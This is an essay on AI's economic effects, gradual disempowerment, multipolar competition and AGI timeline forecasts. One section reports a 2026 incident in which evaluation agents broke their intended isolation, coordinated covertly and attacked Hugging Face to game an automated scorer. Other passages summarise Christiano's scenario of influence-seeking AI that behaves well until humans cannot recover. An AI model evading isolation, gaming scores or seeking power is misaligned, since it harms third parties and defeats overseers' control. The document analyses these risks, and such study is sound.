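In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors have bypassed such tools. A hospital has to buy a prediction system, connect it to its records and train staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing.

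The team cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They argue that the most aggressive adopters will determine the pace of change, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. They accept that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

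This is a good reply to the claim that people will be too worried about errors to use AI, though it is weaker as an argument about economic growth. A doctor who checks a plan with AI may avoid a mistake, but the hospital won't treat many more patients unless it changes its appointments, staffing and equipment. Individual adoption could therefore give AI great influence over decisions before it has much effect on output. The AI Futures team makes a similar point about hours of use, noting that a single conversation with an official can affect a whole country's policy.

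### Sudden jumps in one industry at a time

In November 2026, Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that adoption is often sudden once it makes economic sense. He doubts models in which smoothly improving AI produces smoothly rising output. He thinks a technology does little for an industry until it is useful enough to be worth adopting, after which the industry's productivity rises very fast for a short time and then levels off. He calls the result "a whole bunch of little local Singularities" and cites research by Fiszbein and colleagues on electrification and by Bartel on computer-controlled machines.

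For example, if the AI's error rate fell from 15% to 10%, the insurer would still use a person, who would be cheaper. A further drop to 5% would make the AI cheaper and nearly halve the cost of the task.

Smith's argument is compatible with slow growth in the whole economy. Suppose an economy has 40 industries of equal size, each of which eventually produces 50% more by using AI. If one industry adopts AI each year, total output rises by 1.25% of its original level per year for 40 years. If all of them adopt it within the same two years, total output rises by 50% in that time. Electricity was closer to the first case. AI could be closer to the second, because one improvement in reliability might make it worth using in law, accounting and customer service at once. But the rules and the consequences of errors differ between those fields, which could make some adopt it later than others.

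If Smith is right, flat productivity in an industry is a poor guide to what will happen there next year. The first jumps may also not show up in national averages, so data on single industries would give earlier warning.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that applies to small improvements. The gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) is approximately

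share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. He assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with call-centre workers and writers suggested a 27% saving on labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

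He thought even this was probably too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on savings came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that he expected smaller savings on work that depends more on context.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with much larger inputs. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, AI made people 1.81 times as productive. It assumes that newer models cut the time per task by 8% a year, so after five years tasks take 66% as long as they did in the experiments, and people are 2.75 times as productive as they would be without AI. It then multiplies this 175% gain by the full 19.9% of tasks that are exposed to AI and by labour's 57% share of costs, which gives about 20%.

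That result is too high because it uses the 175% increase in speed, whereas Acemoglu's formula requires the share of cost saved. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast reduces the labour cost of a task by 64%. The corrected result is 7.2%, though the true figure would be somewhat higher if firms bought more of the cheaper work.

| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Saving on the total cost of those tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
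|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| All exposed tasks, with the saving that software releases suggest | 19.9% | 13% | 2.6% |
| All exposed tasks, with the corrected saving from the experiments | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% |
| Half of all tasks, with the same saving | 50% | 36% | 18% |

Evidence from 2026 has changed the first input most. The 19.9% estimate dates from before agents could finish tasks that take a person a week. AI has also become much cheaper, so firms can profitably automate more of what it can do. The evidence on savings is mixed. If the same number of programmers release 30% more software, the labour cost per release falls by 23%, slightly less than the 27% Acemoglu started from. The second row of the table uses this figure.

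Even the last row adds only about 1.7% a year. That would be a very large gain by historical standards, since MacAskill and Moorhouse put normal total factor productivity growth at about 1.25% a year, but it is far from explosive growth.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures only savings on work that people already do, so no plausible inputs could produce an explosion. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) notes that Acemoglu's framework lets AI create new tasks as well as speed up or automate old ones. But the final calculation has only the two factors, and it leaves out new tasks because they have no existing cost to save. Someone who had used this method for electricity in 1890 would have counted the savings on lamps and steam engines but missed radio and refrigerators.

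The formula also leaves out the effects of research. If AI cuts the cost of a laboratory's work by 20%, the formula counts that saving once, but not what the laboratory then discovers or the further research those discoveries make possible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for dismissing these effects in a single sentence, and argues that deep learning could double the growth rate of productivity just by letting more fields make progress with computing power. The criticism is fair, because Acemoglu's estimate is better understood as what generative AI as it was around 2024 would save on existing work, yet it is often quoted as a forecast of everything AI will do.

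### How growth could become explosive

Economists often write output as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and α is about one-third. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26%. Each further doubling of capital adds the same 26% but costs twice as much, so investment alone can't keep growth going.

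If machines could do all the work that people do, building more of them would increase both K and L, so doubling the machines would double output. If their owners reinvested a constant share of that output, the economy would keep growing at a constant rate without any new ideas. If AI also improved technology, A would rise too and growth would accelerate. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2026 paper by Davidson, which finds that automated AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

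MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research organisation Forethought, expect technology to accelerate before physical production does. They claim that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. The ten years would begin soon after AI's total research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they thought likely within two decades.

One 2025 estimate starts from the growth of AI's research workforce. It has the cost of running a model of a given ability falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of equally able AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

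They then use the same equation as the feedback model of AI research, but A now stands for technology in the whole economy. They set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, so r is only about 0.3. At that value, better technology can't sustain an acceleration by itself, so their result depends on the AI workforce continuing to grow. For progress to be ten times faster, research effort has to jump about 21-fold at once, because some of the work is duplicated. It then has to grow by 40% a year because ideas get harder to find, which brings the total increase over ten years to about 620-fold.

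In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. In their model, that growth produces over 300 years of progress, so the forecast could hold even if the inputs are far off. It is more vulnerable to the objection that research requires more than thinking.

### Factories that build factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how automation could then transform physical production. At first, AI directs human workers through phones or headsets. They estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, very small machines do the building.

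The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it would double in about a year with plenty of AI labour and today's physical technology. Costs would also fall with experience. If costs halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years.

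*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar speed from government data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings each one holds. He calculated how fast the whole system could copy itself if robots supplied the labour. He found that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers.

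Robin Hanson made an earlier version of this argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. He observed that factories can usually double physical capital in weeks or months. Binder's doubling time is longer, partly because it also covers the mines, power stations and buildings that supply those factories.

Binder's calculation assumes that AI can already do all human work at a competitive price, so it is not evidence that AI will reach that point. It also describes an economy already equipped with robots. He estimates that an economy starting from today's factories would take several years to double its total production and about four years to double its electricity generation.

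Robot production isn't growing nearly that fast yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all robot types. A shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Reaching that limit would take about 15 years at the average pace, or about five if production doubled annually. Production of new types may grow faster than the average, and Epoch expects the limit to rise.

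### The bottleneck in dispute

Acemoglu and the Forethought researchers start from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. But even economists who accept that AI may automate almost everything disagree about growth. If AI makes thinking abundant, laboratory work, construction and human trials become the scarce parts of research and production, and these economists disagree about whether more thinking can make up for the shortage.

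MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that cognitive work can largely substitute for physical work. In their version with physical limits, research effort is C^0.7·P^0.3, where C is cognitive work and P is physical work and equipment. The two could instead be strong complements, like cars and drivers, in which case research effort might be, for example, 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P). The table compares the two formulas when physical work stays the same.

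| Increase in cognitive work | Increase in research effort if thinking can replace physical work | Increase if the two are strong complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.3 times |
| 10,000 times | 631 times | 3.3 times |

Under the first formula, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires roughly 10,000 times more cognitive work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily supplies. No number of AI researchers would be enough under the second formula. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti that is closer to the second. In their model, tasks substitute poorly for one another, and those that improve slowly hold back the rest.

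MacAskill and Moorhouse give good reasons to expect more than the second formula allows. AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly while drug development lagged. But they tried a more pessimistic model too, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In that model, ten million times more effort gave growth of just under 20% a year, not far above the 15% they needed. They concede that the case becomes unclear once ideas also get harder to find.

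Physical work doesn't have to stay constant. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formally defines a bottleneck task: for output to grow without limit, either the amount of the task done must also grow without limit, or one more unit of it must become infinitely valuable. Robots that could do the task would remove the constraint. In the paper's model, human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power only if automating some essential physical task is infinitely expensive. With limited computing power, a large but finite cost can be enough to keep human labour necessary.

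Binder argues that a few tasks robots can't do would matter less than people think. If humans still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. The argument is convincing for jobs that most people could learn. It doesn't apply when the constraint is time. For example, adding staff can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. But a slow drug trial wouldn't stop anyone from building factories, so physical output could grow very fast while medicine improved slowly.

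An industrial explosion would also be a slow way to exploit a short lead. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lead means only 1.5 times the production. If doubling takes about four years, as he expects for electricity at the start, a seven-month lead means about 11% more.

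## Assessing how many limited systems could change society together

If factories take years to build, a short lead in AI is hard to exploit, which is a reason to doubt that one actor will dominate everyone else. Many limited systems could still change society a great deal together, as millions of cars changed the shape of cities without any driver planning it.

AI systems that are too limited to transform the world alone could still transform it together. People could lose influence because institutions no longer need them. Competition could push companies and governments to hand over to AI decisions they would rather keep. A network of specialised AI systems could become generally capable even if no single system in it is.

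### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and governments mostly give people some of what they want. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

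Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and run all night, and which has no minimum wage. A company that refuses loses business to one that doesn't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most consumers have money because they work. If they earn less, companies have less reason to produce what they want.
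3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less to gain from healthy, educated citizens.
4. AI takes over work in the police, the army and the civil service, and fewer officials are in a position to refuse an order.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits.

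No AI has to seek power for any of this to happen, and each AI system can do exactly what its owner asked.

To illustrate the third step, suppose taxes on wages provide $60 of every $100 a government collects. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses $30. Once wage taxes provide only $10, the same strike costs it $5. Citizens can still vote, but they have much less to bargain with if the government ignores the result.

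Kulveit and colleagues' historical evidence is that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They also point to oil states, as Drago and Laine do in their "intelligence curse" argument. Two cases weaken this evidence. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong, and pensioners keep their votes and incomes after they stop working. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners are surrounded by working people who expect to retire one day, so neither case shows what happens when institutions need hardly anyone.

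Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income, would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because people would rely on the government for their living just as it came to need them less.

They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice. In the invented example below, people's spending starts at 90% of an economy and grows by 3% a year. AI-run companies' spending on each other's products makes up the rest and grows by 15% a year.

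| Year | People's spending | AI-run companies' spending | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 163 | 164 | 50% |
| 30 | 218 | 662 | 25% |

After 20 years, people spend 81% more than at the start, and most would probably say things were going well. They could later become poorer in absolute terms if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. Food and housing might then become unaffordable, even while entertainment was almost free.

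The argument for gradual disempowerment is weaker if AI stays close to its present level. AI advances gradually in these scenarios, but it ends up outcompeting people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped when AI did a third of all work, governments and companies would still need people for the rest. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger mainly from the most capable AI in the limited row of the two-by-two table.

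Rising wages wouldn't refute the argument, however. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. They suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI spends without supervision. The last two would be more useful as early warnings, because a company can hand over decisions while it still employs many people.

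### Competition that nobody can leave

Paul Christiano and the AI researcher Andrew Critch have each explained why stopping might be difficult, even if people disliked where this was heading.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that trial and error works well for any goal people can measure quickly, and that AI makes it far more powerful. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might find that discouraging reports works better than preventing crimes. People would notice and choose a better measure. But as the systems grew more complicated, finding better measures would become a job for AI too, and people would need a way to measure how well it did that job.

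*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) focuses on competition. In its story, companies automate their management, trade with each other faster than people can follow, and end up as a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. Critch varies the details, such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, but every version ends the same way because slower companies lose business to faster ones. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may achieve little, since another would take its place.

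Pressure to automate can spread from one company to its suppliers. Suppose a company makes tables and buys from a sawmill, a metalworks and a haulier. A manager approves every order, which takes two days. A rival lets AI place its orders and delivers two days sooner, so shops start to prefer it. The company then hands its own ordering to AI, which revises orders several times a day as prices change. The sawmill, which answers emails by hand, keeps missing the revisions and has to automate its sales or lose the account. Once all four businesses have automated, a manager at any one of them who insists on reading contracts holds up the other three. So managers read only contracts worth more than $10,000, and later only those worth more than $100,000.

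The AI systems cut costs and delivery times, as their owners asked. Nobody asked them to keep a second sawmill open in case the first burned down, so they send every order to the cheapest sawmill, and the others close. When the table company's owner discovers this, she wants to bring back the checks. A table sells for $100 and costs $97 to make, and checking would add $4. If she alone adds the checks, she either loses $1 on every table or raises her price and loses customers. If every table maker had to add them, they could all charge $104 and keep their $3 profit. Every owner might prefer that requirement, but none of them can impose it on the others.

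A government could require the checks. In another version of Critch's story, governments demand more reporting, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline in importance. Christiano likewise expects a state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily.

These are stories, and the strength of the competitive pressure is an empirical question. Airlines and drug companies compete fiercely under expensive safety rules, which work because every competitor in the market has to obey them. Critch acknowledges that industries have sometimes raced to improve their standards, and that competition works differently from one industry to another. A rule is easier to keep when the authorities can see violations and companies can't escape it by moving abroad. Table making would probably meet both conditions. Rules on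 military AI would be much harder to keep, because states hide what they have and nobody can make them obey.

Competition alone would not produce Critch's ending, in which the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. If the automated companies' AI systems still serve shareholders, the shareholders receive the profits and can spend them on food and clean air. Critch's scenario ends in extinction partly because the companies have objectives that nobody chose or understands, which is a fault in the AI systems themselves. Competition better explains why people stop checking what AI does than why AI would do something fatal. The two problems do make each other worse, since a faulty objective is more dangerous when nobody has time to look for it.

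The second half of *What failure looks like* describes such faults. Christiano worries that training could produce some AI systems that want influence for its own sake. They would behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, but would stop once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off others. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

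In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he returned to why delegation is hard to stop. Once people have delegated most work to an enormous number of AI workers, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers together are powerful enough to prevent a reversal. Nearly everyone "doing anything in the world", by then largely AI, would oppose reversing it. But this describes the end of the process. In its first year, the table company could still rehire a purchasing manager, so the best time to reverse a delegation is while people who know the job are still available.

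### General ability from specialised agents

Both arguments so far treat AI systems as separate workers, but the systems might also combine. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. They define AGI as AI able to perform any task that humans routinely can and, like Drexler with his AI services, expect this ability to belong to the whole collection rather than to any one agent.

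They give the example of a financial report that four agents produce together, though none has the tools to produce it alone. One agent manages the project. It asks a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. The managing agent then combines the results.

Businesses have a reason to build groups of specialized AI agents, because the best model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the pace will depend on the cost of deploying agents, so the slow adoption that economists observe would delay a patchwork of agents too. But they also describe how it could arrive suddenly. If someone introduced a much better managing agent, every specialist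 in the network would immediately become more useful without any individual model improving.

How much a group gains depends on whether its members have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three agents can do 60% of the kinds of task in an office. Together they can do about 94% if their gaps are unrelated, but only 60% if their gaps are the same. To reach 94%, the managing agent must also know which agent to give each task. Delegating doesn't help when no agent in the group has the required skill. For example, METR's staff found nothing useful in any model's attempt to design new evaluations, and passing the task from one of those models to another might not have helped.

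The financial report is also an easy example, since its steps are known in advance and someone could build the four agents into one product. Tomašev and colleagues propose a better test, which is whether groups routinely solve problems that no member can solve, in enough fields to count as general ability. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Testing models one at a time would not reveal either sign. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a patchwork that included people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

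Many limited systems may still have only a few owners. Thousands of agents from different businesses could all run on models from three developers, and five companies own most of the world's AI chips.

### What 700 agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the most striking evidence of agents acting together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of these agents then joined the attack.

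METR concluded that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The agents also organised themselves into a division of labour that nobody had designed. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that could be traced back to it. Tomašev and colleagues had warned about unplanned networks seven months earlier, and the incident makes that part of their argument much more credible.

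Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few separate escapes or a single agent with several helpers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Her surprise is informative because she studies these risks professionally.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were still trying to get passing scores. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by another of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents may cooperate across boundaries their developer intended, but it provides little evidence that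 they aim to rule anyone.

It doesn't show general ability, because the agents all had the same kind of task, in a field where AI is unusually strong. It also doesn't show that agents from rival companies would cooperate. Greenblatt reports that one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. An agent can easily cooperate with a copy of itself that has the same problem.

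The group was also badly mistaken about how the scorer worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to get passing scores, but they believed the scorer would detect it. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around a check that, as far as METR knows, didn't exist, and adding more agents increased the wasted effort.

The investigation has limits too. METR had to rely on AI to read most of the records, though it describes that AI as often unreliable, and the records were slightly incomplete. The investigators didn't examine earlier episodes, although Greenblatt mentions that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

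The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, questions the alarm over swarms. He objects to inflammatory descriptions of the events and remarks that a swarm somehow seems scarier than a single entity. He has a point, since we can tell little about what agents can do from how many there are. Naam's low estimates of reliability on real work suggest a more specific doubt. If every task in a long project has to succeed and the agents can't detect their own errors, the chance of success is the same whether one agent does all the tasks or each agent does one.

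Large groups do much better at tasks where one success is enough, such as some cyberattacks. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a weakness, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9%. The July attack therefore probably makes swarms look more capable as workers than they are, but gives a fairly accurate idea of how dangerous they could be as attackers.

### When many systems make each other safer

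Having many AI systems could also protect people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a deceptive AI would have a better chance of fooling a single organisation in charge of AI, because that organisation would test it less thoroughly than many developers and users would. The public regularly finds faults in released models that the companies' own testers missed. Competitors also have a reason to publicise each other's failures. If one country adopts a bad policy on AI, others can see the results and choose differently.

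Mistakes can also stay local. Suppose ten electricity companies each depend on an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all ten go down on 1% of days. If they use different models that fail independently, exactly one company goes down on about 9% of days, and two or more go down on only about 0.4%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when only one company fails, the other nine can help.

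The benefit disappears if the systems aren't really different. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents built on one model can all make the same error at the same moment, and that this looks like agreement. If a bank has three copies of a model check each loan, it can get three confident approvals either because the loan is sound or because the copies share a blind spot. The agents in the July incident, most of them copies of one model, shared a false belief for days.

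Buying models from different companies may not be enough to get independent checks either. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could later make models from other developers behave the same way. Distillation could have a similar effect, since a model trained on another model's outputs may copy its mistakes along with its skills. Testing whether two models fail on the same questions is a better way to judge their independence than checking whether they come from different companies.

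The owners have to be independent as well. A company that owns both the AI that writes a contract and the AI that reviews it can weaken the review whenever it is inconvenient. Separate owners can still collude, and Tomašev and colleagues list collusion between agents among the risks of agent markets. They also note that when many agents contribute to a harm, it is hard to establish who was responsible, and nobody can correct the fault without knowing that.

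*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could help with the competition problem too. Personal AI agents could make it much easier to find partners, negotiate terms and verify that everyone keeps a promise. In principle, the table makers' agents could agree that all of them will bring back the checks. But the agents could also agree to raise the price of tables, which is why competition law restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to bring back the checks would therefore need a regulator who can distinguish it from price-fixing.

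None of this helps a business that can no longer operate without the AI it wants to correct. If an electricity company discovers a fault in its AI, it needs either a second system ready to take over or engineers who still know how to run the grid by hand. Both cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so they are among the first things competition encourages a company to cut.

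## Putting dates and probabilities on the scenarios

How long a business has to arrange such a backup depends on how quickly AI improves, and forecasters' timelines differ by decades. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027. Earlier that year, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI in 2050. The gap is partly real disagreement, but the two groups are also dating different events and making different assumptions.

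### A procedure for forecasting

Five steps make a forecast easier to check:

1. Name the event precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. "AGI by 2030" is too vague, because people define AGI in many ways.
2. State the conditions, such as no war between major powers and no pause in AI development.
3. Break the event into links that all have to hold.
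4. Estimate the probability of each link on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiply the results.
5. Write down in advance what would change each estimate.

Even experienced forecasters can forget to state the conditions their forecasts depend on. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed they didn't. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

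To turn such a forecast into a prediction of what will happen, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose an event has a one-in-three chance of happening within a year if developers press ahead, but a 5% chance if they slow down. If there is a 40% chance that they slow down, the overall probability is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 22%.

### Which event each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher could take over AI research as a whole. A top-expert-dominating AI would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. thezvi lists other events people have in mind when they discuss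 AI timelines, including the point when human decisions stop mattering and a takeover everyone can see.

The table includes two forecasts from November 2026 that thezvi quotes. One is from the AI Futures Project, and the other is from Paul Christiano, whose forecast is described in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). The older forecasts include one from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from thousands of volunteers, and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The oldest comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024).

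| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition | Before or after METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | After |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | After |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers don't slow down | After |
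| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Before |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 | None | Before |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 | It happens before 2100 | Before |
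| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | Before |

Only the November forecasts take account of METR's report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project called the report the biggest single source for its update. Christiano named two large influences on his thinking in recent months, the report and AI's results in mathematics and computer science. If METR's estimate proves too high, both forecasters will have to revise their dates in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. thezvi read the same report and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

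Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, describes the event Christiano forecast as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Developers could build such an AI without losing control of it. Christiano thought the chance of losing control within a year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much.

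The institute's expert forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at 80%, and 2050 is their median date if it does. Their definition is also demanding, because a single occupation that AI can't master could delay the date by years. AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still not meet the definition in 2040. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. That event is very similar to the institute's AGI, so the two groups really do disagree about timing.

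Small changes in wording can also shift a forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when people could fully automate every occupation. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks. Quoting only one of these dates could make AI researchers seem much more confident or much more doubtful about AI than they are.

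Someone could expect AGI soon and still expect the economy to look fairly ordinary in 2030. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast economic growth if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. With moderate progress, they typically expected an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Even with rapid progress towards AGI, only the AI specialists typically expected growth above 4%. Klement suspects that the specialists were partly promoting their own industry. He may be right, but the economists could equally have underestimated what such capable AI would do.

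### How much the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model did. The team then forecast superintelligence for 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cites The Guardian. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

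Much of the reversal probably stems from one assumption about how much AI research would speed up before AI could do all the coding. The December dates were later in large part because the team had come to expect less speed-up, but METR's report suggested a larger one. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that followed.

Many other forecasters changed direction too. Rob Wiblin, the host at 80,000 Hours, recorded a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, but experts were already shortening them again by the time he published it, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI, doubled his estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30% in *AIs can now often do massive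 easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

A simple model in the August update shows why the dates are so unstable. Let u be the speed-up that AI gives programmers, so that u = 2 means they work twice as fast. The AI Futures Project assumed that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles every d months, and that the automated coder arrives when u reaches 20. The time left is then

d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The table changes one of these estimates at a time and counts from August 2026.

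| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (average in an Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
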